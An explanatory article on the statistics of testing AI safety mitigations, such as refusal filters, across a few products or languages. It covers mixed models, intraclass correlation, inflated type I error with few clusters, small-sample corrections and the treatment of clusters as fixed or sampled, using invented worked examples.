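# Testing a Safety Mitigation across a Few Products or Languages: Mixed-Model Tests with Few Clusters

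## Clusters, designs and the models used to test a mitigation

A safety mitigation is a change to an AI system intended to make harmful behaviour rarer, such as a filter that blocks dangerous requests, an extra round of training, or a stricter set of standing instructions. Developers test mitigations by running many prompts through the system with and without the change and counting how often the output is harmful. Thousands of prompts may come from only a few products, languages or models. Statisticians call the prompts from each one a cluster, and a common regression for clustered data is the generalized linear mixed model (GLMM). Much of what they know about GLMMs with few clusters comes from medicine, where researchers often have to test a treatment in only a few hospitals or villages.

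A company wants to test a new refusal filter, a component that checks each exchange and stops the answer if the exchange looks dangerous. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* work this way, using a probe that needs little compute to check all traffic and pass suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that this system flagged 0.05% of live traffic in a trial. The company testing the new filter has six products built on one language model, including a coding assistant, a tutoring app and a customer-service agent. It runs 500 prompts in each, 3,000 in all, and records whether each response is harmful. It wants to know whether the filter works, and it wants the answer to hold for the products it launches next year.

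The 500 prompts in the tutoring app all run with the same system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer places ahead of the user's message), tools and settings. If that system prompt happens to make the model cautious, all 500 results shift together. An analysis that treats all 3,000 responses as independent ignores this shared effect. Running another 500 prompts in the tutoring app would make the estimate for that app more precise but would add almost no information about the coding assistant.

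The system prompt is one such shared influence. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, put the same benchmark requests to 13 models under eight families of system prompt. Models refused 20.8% of the time under prompts that stressed refusal and 15.5% under the other families. The system prompt mostly changed how willing a model was to refuse any request, safe or unsafe, and had a smaller and less consistent effect on how well the model distinguished between the two. All 13 models were more willing to refuse under prompts that stressed refusal than under prompts that stressed answering.

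Safety results also vary by language. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports a joint exercise by government AI safety institutes that tested two models in ten languages with over 6,000 newly translated prompts. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, only about 50% of responses to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) were acceptable for at least one model, compared with the models' overall averages of 85.1% and 73.7%. Filters vary as well. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) examined a classifier in eleven languages and found that it missed 19% of harmful cases in its best language and 54% in its worst. Vij and colleagues used thousands of prompts, but for a claim about languages in general their sample size is ten, the number of languages. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural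 values in language models, uses the ecologist Hurlbert's term "pseudoreplication" for the mistake of pooling repeated measurements of one unit as if they were separate units.

### Two ways to run the test

The company could switch the filter on in three products and leave the other three alone. Each cluster then either has the mitigation or lacks it, which makes this a whole-cluster design. It is the design of the ordinary cluster-randomized trial, in which, as Hemming, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Covariate adjustment in cluster randomised trials*, explain, researchers assign entire schools, hospitals or communities at random to one treatment or another. With invented figures, the results might look like this:

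| Product | Filter | Harmful responses |
|---|---|---|
| A | off | 14% |
| B | off | 7% |
| C | off | 12% |
| D | on | 6% |
| E | on | 9% |
| F | on | 3% |

The comparison runs between products. A, B and C average 11%, D, E and F average 6%, and the gap is 5 percentage points.

Alternatively, the company could run every product's prompts twice, once with the filter and once without. This is a within-cluster design:

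| Product | Filter off | Filter on | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14% | 9% | −5 |
| B | 7% | 5% | −2 |
| C | 12% | 7% | −5 |
| D | 10% | 6% | −4 |
| E | 13% | 9% | −4 |
| F | 4% | 3% | −1 |

Each product is now its own control, and the average change is −3.5 points. The extra column also shows that D, E and F would have averaged 9% without the filter, against 11% for the other three, so 2 of the 5 points in the first result had nothing to do with the filter. Random assignment means that such a difference arises by chance, but it doesn't remove the difference, and Hemming and colleagues warn that large imbalances between the arms become much more likely when few units are randomized.

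Evaluators can usually use the within-cluster design to test a filter, because a filter is easy to switch off. Gupta and Tanwisuth used this design with models as the clusters, testing every model with every family of system prompt. A company that has already moved three products to a new configuration and can no longer run the old one can only compare whole clusters. One difficulty with the within-cluster design is that the effect varies from product to product (from 1 point to 5 here). A mixed model can represent that variation with a random slope, which lets the effect in each cluster differ from the average by its own amount.

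### The regression models

For a yes-or-no outcome such as "the response was harmful", the usual model is a logistic GLMM with a random intercept:

log[pᵢⱼ / (1 − pᵢⱼ)] = β₀ + β₁xᵢⱼ + uᵢ,  with uᵢ ~ Normal(0, τ²)

The index i runs over the K clusters, here the six products, and j runs over the prompts within a cluster. pᵢⱼ is the probability that prompt j in product i draws a harmful response, and the left-hand side, the logit, is the log odds of that response. xᵢⱼ is 1 if the filter is on for that prompt and 0 if it is off; in a whole-cluster design it is the same for every prompt in a product. β₀ is the log odds of harm in a typical product with the filter off. β₁ is the effect of the filter on the log odds, and its exponential is an odds ratio, so a β₁ of −0.69 means that the filter halves the odds.

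The remaining term, uᵢ, is the random intercept, which raises or lowers the baseline for all of product i's prompts. β₀ and β₁ are fixed effects, unknown constants that the analyst wants to estimate, whereas the model treats the six values of uᵢ as draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance τ². If τ² is 0.17, the standard deviation is 0.41 on the logit scale. If a typical product has a 10% rate of harmful responses, products one standard deviation below and above it have rates of about 7% and 14%.

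Because the model holds uᵢ constant when it compares filter on with filter off, exp(β₁) is the odds ratio within a given product. Hemming and colleagues call this the cluster-specific effect and consider it the relevant one for someone deciding whether to adopt an intervention in their own cluster. The odds ratio for the whole population of users, averaged over products, is somewhat closer to 1. The two log odds ratios differ by only about 3% at τ² = 0.17, according to an approximation used in *Cluster randomised trials with a binary outcome* (Thompson, Leyrat and colleagues, 2022). The gap widens as products differ more.

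AI evaluations already use models of this family. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) fits logistic GLMMs to benchmark results with a random intercept for each prompt, to account for repeated runs of the same prompt. The prompts are the clusters, and a benchmark can have hundreds of them. The same model with a random intercept for each product instead has only six clusters.

Some outcomes are counts: the number of forbidden actions an agent takes in a session, say. The Poisson GLMM replaces the logit with a logarithm:

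Yᵢⱼ ~ Poisson(λᵢⱼ),  log λᵢⱼ = log Tᵢⱼ + β₀ + β₁xᵢⱼ + uᵢ

Yᵢⱼ is the count for session j in product i, and λᵢⱼ is its expected value. Tᵢⱼ is the exposure, such as the number of steps in the session, so a session with twice as many steps has twice the expected count. exp(β₁) is now a rate ratio, and uᵢ has the same role as before.

A Poisson count has a variance equal to its mean, but real counts usually vary more, because a few sessions go badly wrong while most have no problems. The negative binomial GLMM allows for this by multiplying each λᵢⱼ by a random factor from a gamma distribution with mean 1 and variance 1/φ. Within a cluster, the variance of the count becomes λᵢⱼ + λᵢⱼ²/φ, so a small φ means much more variation than a Poisson model allows. Górczak, Burzykowski and Claesen (2025), in *A hierarchical negative-binomial model for analysis of correlated sequencing data*, combine a gamma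 factor and a normal random effect in this way for gene-sequencing counts. The model still needs the random intercept uᵢ, because without it the analysis treats prompts from the same product as independent evidence, even with the gamma factor included.

### How much a cluster's prompts repeat one another

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the total variance that lies between clusters. At 0, knowing which product a prompt came from says nothing about its result; at 1, all the prompts in a product give the same result. For the logistic model the software usually prints

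ICC = τ² / (τ² + π²/3)

The formula assumes that each response has a hidden continuous score and is harmful if that score passes a threshold. Within a cluster, the score follows a logistic distribution with variance π²/3, or about 3.29. With τ² = 0.17, the ICC is 0.17/(0.17 + 3.29), or about 0.05. The Poisson model has no equally simple formula because, as *Intracluster correlation coefficients in the Greater Mekong Subregion for sample size calculations* (2019) points out, its residual variance is not constant.

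The ICC determines how much the clustering costs. For clusters of n prompts each, the variance of an average grows by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (n − 1) × ICC

Software may report the ICC on the logit scale. Martin, Girling and colleagues (2016), in *Intra-cluster and inter-period correlation coefficients for cross-sectional cluster randomised controlled trials*, caution that this figure describes the hidden score and should not go straight into the design effect. The design effect needs the correlation between the yes-or-no outcomes themselves, which depends on how common the outcome is. Thompson and colleagues weight clusters using a version of the ICC that replaces π²/3 with 1/[p(1 − p)], and this version is a fair approximation to that correlation. At a harmful-response rate of 10%, the replacement term is 11.1, and the ICC drops from 0.05 to about 0.015.

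For the six products with 500 prompts each, the design effect is therefore 1 + 499 × 0.015, or about 8.5, so the 3,000 prompts provide roughly as much information as 350 independent ones. The logit-scale figure would have given a design effect of 26 and an effective sample of about 115. Adding more prompts from the same six products hardly helps. Increasing the total to 30,000 would raise the effective sample only to about 395, and its upper limit is 6/0.015, or 400. This arithmetic applies to a whole-cluster comparison. In a within-cluster design, the shared baseline cancels when the analyst subtracts one column from the other.

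Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, applied the same reasoning to language-model benchmarks with clustered standard errors, which fall between the errors you would get by counting each cluster as a single observation and by counting every question separately. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) connects that approach to the mixed model. A random intercept per passage or language recovers the within-cluster covariance in Miller's formula if questions are about equally alike in every cluster. When questions are much more alike in some clusters than in others, the single τ² is a compromise across clusters, and Miller's estimator, which uses the observed residuals, works better.

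### Tests, error rates and cut-offs

The null hypothesis is that the filter does nothing, β₁ = 0. A test that rejects this hypothesis when it is true commits a type I error, and the type I error rate is how often that happens over many repetitions of the study. Analysts conventionally aim for a nominal rate of 5%. Statisticians usually check by simulation whether a test achieves this rate. They generate thousands of datasets in which the treatment has no effect, run the test on each, and count the rejections. Li and Redden (2015), in *Comparing denominator degrees of freedom approximations for the generalized linear mixed model*, simulated 5,000 datasets per scenario, enough that the rejection rate of a sound test should fall between 4.4% and 5.6%. They call a test above that range liberal and one below it conservative. A conservative test produces fewer false positives but tends to have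 less power, which is the chance of detecting a real effect.

The Wald test divides the estimate of β₁ by its standard error. In large samples, this ratio follows a standard normal distribution under the null hypothesis, so the analyst rejects the null when the ratio lies beyond ±1.96. The likelihood-ratio test (LRT) fits the model with and without β₁ and doubles the difference between the two maximized log-likelihoods. The analyst rejects the null when the result exceeds 3.84, which is 1.96 squared. With plenty of clusters, the two tests nearly always agree. Li and Redden prefer Wald statistics for GLMMs because LRTs are unreliable in small to moderate samples, but they also want a stricter reference distribution than the normal.

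The stricter reference is a t distribution (or, for the squared statistic, an F distribution). The standard error in a whole-cluster comparison depends on τ², and six products give only a rough estimate of τ². A t distribution allows for that uncertainty with heavier tails than the normal, and its degrees of freedom determine how heavy they are. In the simplest whole-cluster design, one natural choice is K − 2, the number of clusters minus one for each of the two averages being compared. With six products, this gives 4 degrees of freedom and raises the cut-off from 1.96 to 2.776. A Wald ratio of 2.3 then has a p-value of 0.083, whereas the normal distribution would have given 0.021 and led to a claim of success. With 20 clusters the cut-off is 2.101, and the choice between the t and the normal seldom matters, but with four clusters the cut-off is 4.303. Other methods estimate the degrees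 of freedom, also called the denominator degrees of freedom, from the data.

### Fitting the model

The software estimates β₁ and τ² by finding the values that make the observed data most probable. Because uᵢ is not observed, the probability of a product's 500 results is an average over every value uᵢ could take, weighted by how likely each value is. This average is an integral. It has an exact formula when the outcome is continuous and normally distributed, but the software has to approximate it for binary and count outcomes.

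The Laplace approximation finds the value of uᵢ that best fits the cluster, where the curve under the integral peaks, and replaces the curve with a normal one that has the same height and curvature there. It is fast and often accurate. Hamasha (2026) reports in *A reproducible, diagnostic-guided hybrid Laplace workflow for generalized linear mixed models* that it becomes less accurate when outcomes are sparse or clusters carry little information, because the true curve is then lopsided. A well-defended product rarely produces harmful responses, so 500 prompts with two harmful responses may provide less information about uᵢ than their number suggests.

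Adaptive Gauss–Hermite quadrature evaluates the curve at several points around the peak and takes a weighted sum of the results. With a single point it is the Laplace approximation, as Górczak and colleagues note. Using more points improves accuracy, but the computation required rises steeply with the number of random effects. In Hamasha's rare-event test, using 15 points reduced the average error on the worst clusters' log-likelihoods from 0.053 to 0.00014.

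Pseudo-likelihood avoids the integral. It converts the binary or count data into an approximately continuous pseudo-outcome, fits an ordinary linear mixed model to that, and uses the fit to compute a better pseudo-outcome, repeating these steps until the estimates converge. *Penalized quasi-likelihood* is a closely related method. *Fitting the Fractional Polynomial Model to Non-Gaussian Longitudinal Data* (2017) lists it, the Laplace approximation and quadrature as the three common ways to fit a GLMM. Thompson and colleagues note that pseudo-likelihood performs less well than adaptive quadrature when there are many clusters.

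Maximum likelihood and restricted maximum likelihood differ in how they estimate τ², the variance between clusters. Maximum likelihood treats the fixed effects as known exactly, although they are estimated from the same few clusters. The two fitted group averages lie as close to the data as possible, so the products appear to vary less around them than they really do. Dividing by n − 1 in a sample variance corrects the same problem. In a balanced whole-cluster comparison of six product averages, maximum likelihood divides the sum of squared deviations by 6 instead of 4, so its estimate is on average two-thirds of the true variance. Restricted maximum likelihood removes the fixed effects before estimating the variance, which corrects most of the shortfall.

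The restriction was devised for linear models. Pseudo-likelihood can use it directly because it fits a linear model at every step, but Thompson and colleagues know of no equivalent for adaptive quadrature. An analyst with six products therefore has to choose between the more accurate integral from adaptive quadrature and the less biased estimate of τ² from pseudo-likelihood with the restriction.

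## Why ordinary Wald and likelihood-ratio tests reject too often

The cut-offs of 1.96 for the Wald test and 3.84 for the LRT rely on a large number of clusters. Working out how inaccurate they are with six or ten clusters usually takes a simulation, but in one case a few lines of algebra give the exact answer. Suppose that K products are in a whole-cluster test, half with the filter and half without, and that every product supplies the same very large number of prompts.

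### From a mixed model to a t-test

With enough prompts, the observed log odds of a harmful response in product i, written ℓᵢ, settles on its true value. Only one value of uᵢ is then compatible with the product's results, so the integral that makes a GLMM hard to fit is no longer a difficulty. A model for K numbers remains:

ℓᵢ = β₀ + β₁xᵢ + uᵢ,  with uᵢ ~ Normal(0, τ²)

This is the model behind the ordinary two-sample t-test. For counts, ℓᵢ is a log rate and the algebra is the same. In *Multilevel Analysis with Few Clusters*, Elff, Heisig and colleagues prove a more general version for continuous outcomes. Without noise inside the clusters, a multilevel model reduces to a regression on cluster means, and its Wald statistic follows a t distribution whose degrees of freedom depend on the number of clusters. In *Inference with Difference-in-Differences and Other Panel Data*, Donald and Lang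 (2007) showed that the usual large-sample theory is also a poor guide when economists compare a few groups over time, and that in some cases the statistic follows a t distribution.

Let D be the difference between the average ℓᵢ with the filter and the average without it. Let S be the sum of squared deviations of the ℓᵢ from the average of their own arm. Each arm has K/2 products, so the variance of D is 4τ²/K. The analyst has to put an estimate in place of τ². Restricted likelihood uses S/(K − 2), and maximum likelihood uses S/K. The test statistics are then:

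Wald, restricted likelihood:  D / √[4S / (K(K − 2))] = t

Wald, maximum likelihood:  D / √[4S / K²] = t × √[K / (K − 2)]

LRT:  K × log[1 + t² / (K − 2)]

Here t is the ordinary two-sample t-statistic, with K − 2 degrees of freedom. The LRT formula comes from the maximized log-likelihood, which is −(K/2) × log(sum of squares / K) plus a constant. The sum of squares is S when the model includes β₁. Removing β₁ means measuring each product's deviation from the overall average, which increases the sum to S + KD²/4. The LRT statistic is twice the difference between the two log-likelihoods, or K × log[1 + KD²/(4S)], and KD²/(4S) equals t²/(K − 2). *An Exact, Unified Distributional Characterization of Statistics used to Test Linear Hypotheses* (Parker, 2010) gives the corresponding formulas for any linear regression with normal errors.

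All of these statistics increase with the absolute value of t, so they rank datasets in the same order. *The Relation Among the Likelihood Ratio-, Wald-, and Lagrange Multiplier Tests* (Kohler, 1982) concluded that they are transformations of a single test and agree when each is compared with its proper cut-off. They disagree in practice because analysts use the same large-sample cut-off for all of them. The maximum-likelihood Wald statistic is never smaller than the LRT statistic, so the Wald test rejects at least as often. *Conflict among Criteria for Testing Hypotheses in the Multivariate Linear Regression Model* (Berndt and Savin, 1977) established this ordering of the two statistics for linear regression in general.

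With six products, the correct cut-off for t is 2.776. The restricted-likelihood Wald test rejects when t passes 1.96, the LRT when it passes 1.89, and the maximum-likelihood Wald test when it passes 1.60. The t distribution converts these thresholds into error rates:

| Clusters (K) | Wald, restricted likelihood | Wald, maximum likelihood | LRT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 18.9% | 30.0% | 21.4% |
| 6 | 12.2% | 18.5% | 13.1% |
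| 10 | 8.6% | 11.8% | 8.9% |
| 20 | 6.6% | 7.9% | 6.7% |

A logistic GLMM fitted with the Laplace approximation or adaptive quadrature is a maximum-likelihood fit, so the Wald p-value that the software prints beside the coefficient falls in the worst column. The LRT from the same fit does better. The score test, also called the Lagrange multiplier test, always gives the smallest statistic of the three. With six clusters its error rate here would be only 5.6%, but analysts rarely use it with mixed models.

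The invented results for products A to F show the effect in a single study. Suppose each percentage came from so many prompts that it is exact. The average log odds are −2.13 without the filter and −2.85 with it, an odds ratio of 0.49, and S is 1.02. The maximum-likelihood Wald statistic is −2.13 (p = 0.03), the LRT statistic is 3.38 (p = 0.07), and the restricted-likelihood Wald statistic is −1.74 (p = 0.08). Comparing the restricted-likelihood statistic with a t distribution with 4 degrees of freedom instead gives p = 0.16. A company that looked only at the first p-value would announce that its filter halves the odds of harm, although a useless filter would produce a gap at least this large in about one study in six.

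### A variance that is too low and too uncertain

Part of the excess comes from the downward bias of the maximum-likelihood estimate of τ². With six products, this bias makes the standard error 18% smaller than the restricted-likelihood one. That alone would raise the error rate from 5% to 8.6%, even with the correct t cut-off.

Restricted likelihood removes the bias here, but its Wald test still has an error rate of 12.2% because the normal cut-off assumes that τ² is known rather than estimated. With six products, the estimate falls below half the true variance in 26% of studies and above double the true variance in 9%. When the estimate is half the true value, the standard error is about 30% too small, and a useless filter passes the test 17% of the time. When the estimate is double the true value, a useless filter passes 0.6% of the time. Halving the variance estimate therefore adds about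 12 percentage points to the nominal 5% error rate, while an overestimate can remove at most 5. Elff and colleagues explain that software often ignores this uncertainty because the estimate converges on the true variance as the sample grows, but six products are too few to rely on that convergence.

Running more prompts would not fix either problem. It would make each ℓᵢ more precise, but there would still be only six of them, with four degrees of freedom and the same rough estimate of τ².

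### When the estimated variance is zero

The derivation assumes that nearly all the spread among products is real. If each product has few prompts, or if the products hardly differ, much of the spread is sampling noise. The software estimates this noise from the variation among prompts within each product and attributes the remaining spread to τ². When the products differ less than noise alone would predict, the remainder is negative and the software reports a τ² of zero. Chung, Rabe-Hesketh and colleagues (2013), in *A Nondegenerate Penalized Likelihood Estimator for Variance Parameters in Multilevel Models*, note that this happens often when there are few groups. They propose a penalty that keeps the estimate above zero when zero is implausible, as it would be for a coding assistant and a tutoring app with different system prompts.

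A zero estimate of τ² means the analysis treats all the prompts as independent. If the products do differ, the resulting standard error is too small. But the standard error can't fall below this value, which rules out the most extreme underestimates and can even push the error rate below 5%. For example, with six large products and no real differences between them, the software estimates τ² as zero in about 59% of studies, and the restricted-likelihood Wald test with the 1.96 cut-off rejects 3.8% of the time. The stricter cut-off of 2.776 would lower that to 0.4%, with a heavy loss of power.

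The uncorrected error rate depends on how much of the spread between product averages is real, so adding prompts can raise it. Suppose that the ICC is 0.015, the figure for products with a 10% rate of harmful responses and a τ² of 0.17, and that the product averages are roughly normal. With six products and 50 prompts each, the estimated between-product variance is zero about 31% of the time, and the restricted-likelihood Wald test has an error rate of about 8%. With 500 prompts each, the estimate is zero only 2% of the time, and the error rate rises to about 12%.

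### Error rates in simulations

Kahan, Forbes and colleagues (2016), in *Increased risk of type I errors in cluster randomised trials*, measured type I error rates for continuous outcomes. They simulated 50,000 trials per setting, each with two equal arms, no treatment effect, and between 6 and 100 clusters of equal size. Some trials had clusters the size of a family (5 people, ICC 0.15), and others had clusters the size of a hospital's intake (100 people, ICC 0.01). With six clusters, uncorrected mixed models gave error rates of 8.4% for the small clusters and 8.6% for the large ones. With 70 clusters, the rates were still 5.6% and 5.5%.

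The error rates for six clusters are well below the 12.2% in the table because restricted likelihood sometimes estimates the between-cluster variance as zero. With 100 people per cluster and an ICC of 0.01, real differences between clusters contribute only about half the variance of a cluster's average. The estimate is then zero in about 26% of datasets, which lowers the expected error rate to about 8.5%. Zero estimates are less common in an evaluation with hundreds of prompts per product, so they lower its error rate less.

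Kahan and colleagues also tested generalized estimating equations (GEE), a regression method without random effects that calculates its standard error from the observed scatter of the clusters. With six clusters, its error rate was 18.5% whether the clusters were small or large. This equals the rate for the maximum-likelihood Wald test, and for equal clusters the two standard errors have the same formula, √(4S/K²). The GEE standard error has no floor, so small clusters and low ICCs do not reduce the error rate. With a small-sample correction for either method, or an analysis of the cluster averages, the rate stayed below 5.2% in every setting.

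Nugent and Kleinman (2021), in *Type I error control for cluster randomized trials*, also studied linear models with a random intercept, but over a wider range of conditions. They simulated 10,000 datasets for every combination of four numbers of clusters (10 to 100), four cluster sizes (3 to 50) and seven values of the variance between clusters. The LRT's Type I error rate stayed close to 5% when clusters were small and the ICC was low. The test rejected too often as the ICC rose, and this began at a lower ICC when clusters were larger. With 20 clusters of 50, it already rejected too often at an ICC of 0.01 or 0.02, and with 40 clusters of 50, it did so noticeably once the ICC passed 0.1.

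A Wald test with the stricter K − 2 degrees of freedom held its 5% rate when clusters were large or the ICC was high, but it rejected too rarely when clusters were small and the ICC was low. Which test comes closer to 5% therefore depends on the data, and Nugent and Kleinman suggest that analysts run a small simulation of their own study design before choosing. In their balanced datasets, a plain t-test on the cluster means stayed near 5% throughout. The t-test estimates the total variance of a cluster mean without splitting it into real differences and noise, so it never produces a negative variance estimate that has to be set to zero.

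For a mitigation test with hundreds of prompts per product, the relevant results are those for large clusters, where the LRT rejects too often. An uncorrected Wald test is no safer. Nugent and Kleinman tried residual degrees of freedom, the total number of observations minus the number of coefficients. In the six-product example that would be 2,998, which gives a cut-off indistinguishable from the normal one. This option produced the most false positives of all those they tried, and they warn that SAS may use it by default in a whole-cluster design.

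The same pattern holds outside linear models. Qiu, Cook and Bobb (2022), in *Evaluating tests for cluster-randomized trials with few clusters*, simulated logistic GLMMs and models for counts, using 10 or 20 clusters. Tests with residual degrees of freedom performed well only at an ICC of 0.001, where observations are almost independent. They rejected too often at every higher value, from 0.01 to 0.2. With the same degrees of freedom, the LRT generally rejected less often than the Wald test, as the algebra implies for a maximum-likelihood fit.

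Every test that Qiu and colleagues examined rejected more often as cluster sizes became more variable. *Methods for dealing with unequal cluster sizes in cluster randomized trials*, a scoping review, found the same in most of the work it covered. An evaluator who writes the prompts can avoid this part of the problem by running the same number in every product.

### Corrections in published trials

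Kahan and colleagues reanalysed a real trial similar in size to the six-product test. TRIGGER compared two blood-transfusion policies for patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding, using 936 patients in six clusters, three for each policy. Every method of analysis gave the same estimate, that patients under the restrictive policy received 0.7 fewer units of blood on average. An uncorrected mixed model and an uncorrected GEE both gave a p-value of 0.01. The corrected versions gave 0.04 and 0.15 respectively, and a test on the six cluster averages gave 0.12. The estimated ICC was only 0.01, so the choice of test can matter even when the ICC is low.

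Researchers seldom made the correction. Kahan and colleagues drew a random sample of 100 cluster-randomized trials published in 2011. Half had 25 clusters or fewer, and 69% had fewer than 40, the number that textbooks commonly treat as safe. None of the 46 mixed-model analyses or 21 GEE analyses reported a small-sample correction. Of the 99 trials that stated their number of clusters, 64 had an inflated risk of a false positive. Fifty of these analysed individual patients in fewer than 40 clusters without reporting a correction, and the other 14 didn't report accounting for clustering at all. Some researchers may have applied a correction without mentioning it, and practice may have improved since 2011.

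## The case for treating the tested products or languages as the whole target

The error rates in the previous section are all for sampled clusters, which are drawn from a wider population and stand for it. Sometimes no wider population exists. Suppose the company has withdrawn product F and plans no new products. It now sells only products A to E, can test the filter in all five, and wants to know whether the filter works in them. These five are fixed clusters, because they are the whole target of the conclusion.

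For this company, τ² would be the variance across a population of products that nobody will build, and a correction for having only five clusters would widen the interval to allow for those products. The prompts, however, are a sample, because users will send millions of messages that the company hasn't tested. With 500 prompts per product, ordinary large-sample methods work well.

### What changes when the test is repeated

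A standard error describes how much an estimate would vary if evaluators repeated the test, so it depends on what they would change the second time. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as AI 800-3, makes this point about benchmark questions. It distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is a model's performance on exactly the questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is its performance on all potential questions similar to those. A repeat measurement of benchmark accuracy uses the same questions, so the result varies only because the model's answers are random. A repeat measurement of generalized accuracy uses different questions as well.

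An example from Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* shows the size of the difference. The model's chance of answering correctly varies from question to question, evenly between 0 and 1. The variance of that chance between questions is then 1/12, and a single answer varies around its question's own chance with an average variance of 1/6. With n questions and R answers to each:

variance for generalized accuracy = [1/12 + 1/(6R)] / n

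variance for benchmark accuracy = [1/(6R)] / n

For 200 questions answered once each, the standard errors are 3.5 and 2.9 percentage points. With six answers per question, they fall to 2.4 and 1.2. Collecting more answers per question can bring the second standard error arbitrarily close to zero, but the first can't fall below 2.0.

The same interval can therefore be too wide for one target and too narrow for another. Ye (2026), in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, cites a finding by Zhou and colleagues on coding tests with repeated runs. An interval that pooled all the runs was about twice as wide as it should have been for the fixed set of problems, and about half as wide as it should have been for new problems. Ye considers the fixed set the right target for comparing two models on the same problems or for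 auditing a fixed collection, and the wider population the right target when the problems are meant to represent it.

Keller and colleagues tested 22 language models on the benchmarks GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (a multilingual knowledge test). Their GLMMs give each question a random effect that represents its difficulty. According to *New Report*, NIST's announcement of the work, some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The GLMMs gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simpler averages did, but require more assumptions.

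NIST also used the models to compare named tasks and languages. The tested models averaged roughly 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one about tables of data and one about logical fallacies. On the tables task, their results varied more between questions but less when they answered the same question repeatedly. NIST defines generalized accuracy over a wider population of questions, which doesn't require a population of tasks or languages. The company can likewise treat prompts as random and products as fixed in its own test.

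Miller's clustered standard errors make a similar division. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* brought them to language-model evaluation from the social sciences. Each cluster is a group of related questions. In the reading benchmarks DROP and RACE-H, a cluster is a passage with its questions. In MGSM, a set of 250 mathematics problems in ten languages, a cluster is one problem with all its translations. The languages are therefore not clusters, and the standard error describes how much the score would vary with new problems in the same ten languages. Clustering still made the standard error 1.9 times as large for MGSM and 3 times as large for DROP.

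Miller's formulas assume independently drawn clusters and use a cut-off of 1.96. The paper states no minimum number of clusters, but its three examples have 250, 588 and 1,045 clusters, so they don't support using the same formulas and cut-off when the clusters are five products.

### Sampling and assignment

Researchers usually adjust for clustering because they expect observations in the same group to be correlated. In *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2023) point out that this reasoning doesn't explain why economists adjust by state but not by gender. They say an adjustment is necessary if researchers sampled only some of the clusters in the target population or assigned the treatment by cluster. Otherwise, they advise against adjusting, however strong the correlation within clusters.

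Their variance formula shows how the first condition works. Suppose that the target population has M clusters of equal size, that the researchers sample K of them, and that every cluster has the treatment for the same share of its observations. The effect of the treatment varies across clusters with variance ω². Sampling the clusters then adds this amount to the variance of the estimated average effect:

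(1 − K/M) × ω²/K

When the company tests all five of its products, K/M is 1 and the extra term vanishes, even if the filter works much better in some products than in others. Half of the term remains if the five are a random sample from ten products, and nearly all of it remains if they come from hundreds. The analyst can estimate ω² from the sample but can't learn M from it, so they have to know what the target population is.

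In a 2017 draft of the article, Abadie and colleagues simulated a population of ten million units in 100 clusters. The treatment effect was +1 in half the clusters and −1 in the other half, so the average effect was zero. They sampled 1% of the units, assigned the treatment unit by unit, and repeated the process 10,000 times. The ordinary 95% intervals contained the true average effect 95.0% of the time, and the clustered ones contained it every time. The clustered intervals were too wide because all 100 clusters were in the sample. If the population had contained 1,000 clusters and 100 had been drawn at random, the clustered standard errors would have been correct and the ordinary ones too small.

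In the published article, Abadie and colleagues applied the rule to US census records of 2,632,838 people in 52 clusters (the states, Washington DC and Puerto Rico). They estimated the relation between attending college and log earnings, with a separate baseline for each cluster. The conventional clustered standard error was 0.0276. Their estimator, which accounts for all 52 clusters being in the data, gave 0.0014, close to the unclustered standard error of 0.0012.

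The theorems assume that the number of sampled clusters grows without limit, so they establish which sources of variation belong in the standard error but don't supply a cut-off for a test with only five products. The company doesn't need that cut-off if the products are fixed and the prompts are independent, because its standard error then comes from the variation among the 500 prompts in each product, and large-sample theory for the prompts is enough.

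### One effect per product

The matching regression for a within-cluster design gives every product its own baseline and its own effect:

log[pᵢⱼ / (1 − pᵢⱼ)] = αᵢ + δᵢxᵢⱼ

The αᵢ are the coefficients of the cluster indicators, one for each product, and take the place of the mixed model's β₀ + uᵢ. The effect of the filter in product i is δᵢ. In software, δᵢ is usually expressed as a common effect plus a mitigation-by-cluster interaction, which is the product's departure from the common effect. The model assumes no distribution for the αᵢ or the δᵢ, so the analyst does not have to estimate a variance from five numbers.

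The invented results for products A to E show what the company would report. Suppose the language model gives the same answer to a prompt in both runs, so the only changes are harmful answers that the filter blocked. In product A, the filter blocked harmful answers to 25 of the 500 prompts. Analysing the change for each prompt gives a standard error of 0.97 percentage points, while treating the two runs as separate samples would give 2.0.

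| Product | Change in harmful responses (points) | 95% interval | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −5 | −6.9 to −3.1 | 0.61 |
| B | −2 | −3.2 to −0.8 | 0.70 |
| C | −5 | −6.9 to −3.1 | 0.55 |
| D | −4 | −5.7 to −2.3 | 0.57 |
| E | −4 | −5.7 to −2.3 | 0.66 |

To benefit from this pairing, the company's regression needs a random intercept for each prompt. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* shows the effect of such a term with six language models that answered the same 1,497 questions in 14 subjects. With a random intercept for each subject only, the standard error of the difference between two models was 1.57 points. Adding a random intercept for each question lowered it to 1.30, close to the 1.28 from a direct paired analysis. The company has 2,500 prompts, so estimating their variance isn't a small-sample problem.

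Five separate tests give five chances of a false positive. If the filter did nothing in any product and each test had an error rate of 5%, the chance of at least one false positive would be 23%. The same paper simulated six uncorrected comparisons among four equally good models and found at least one false positive in 19.2% of runs. A Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests, reduced this to 4.2%. For five products, the correction raises the cut-off to 2.58, and all five effects in the table still pass.

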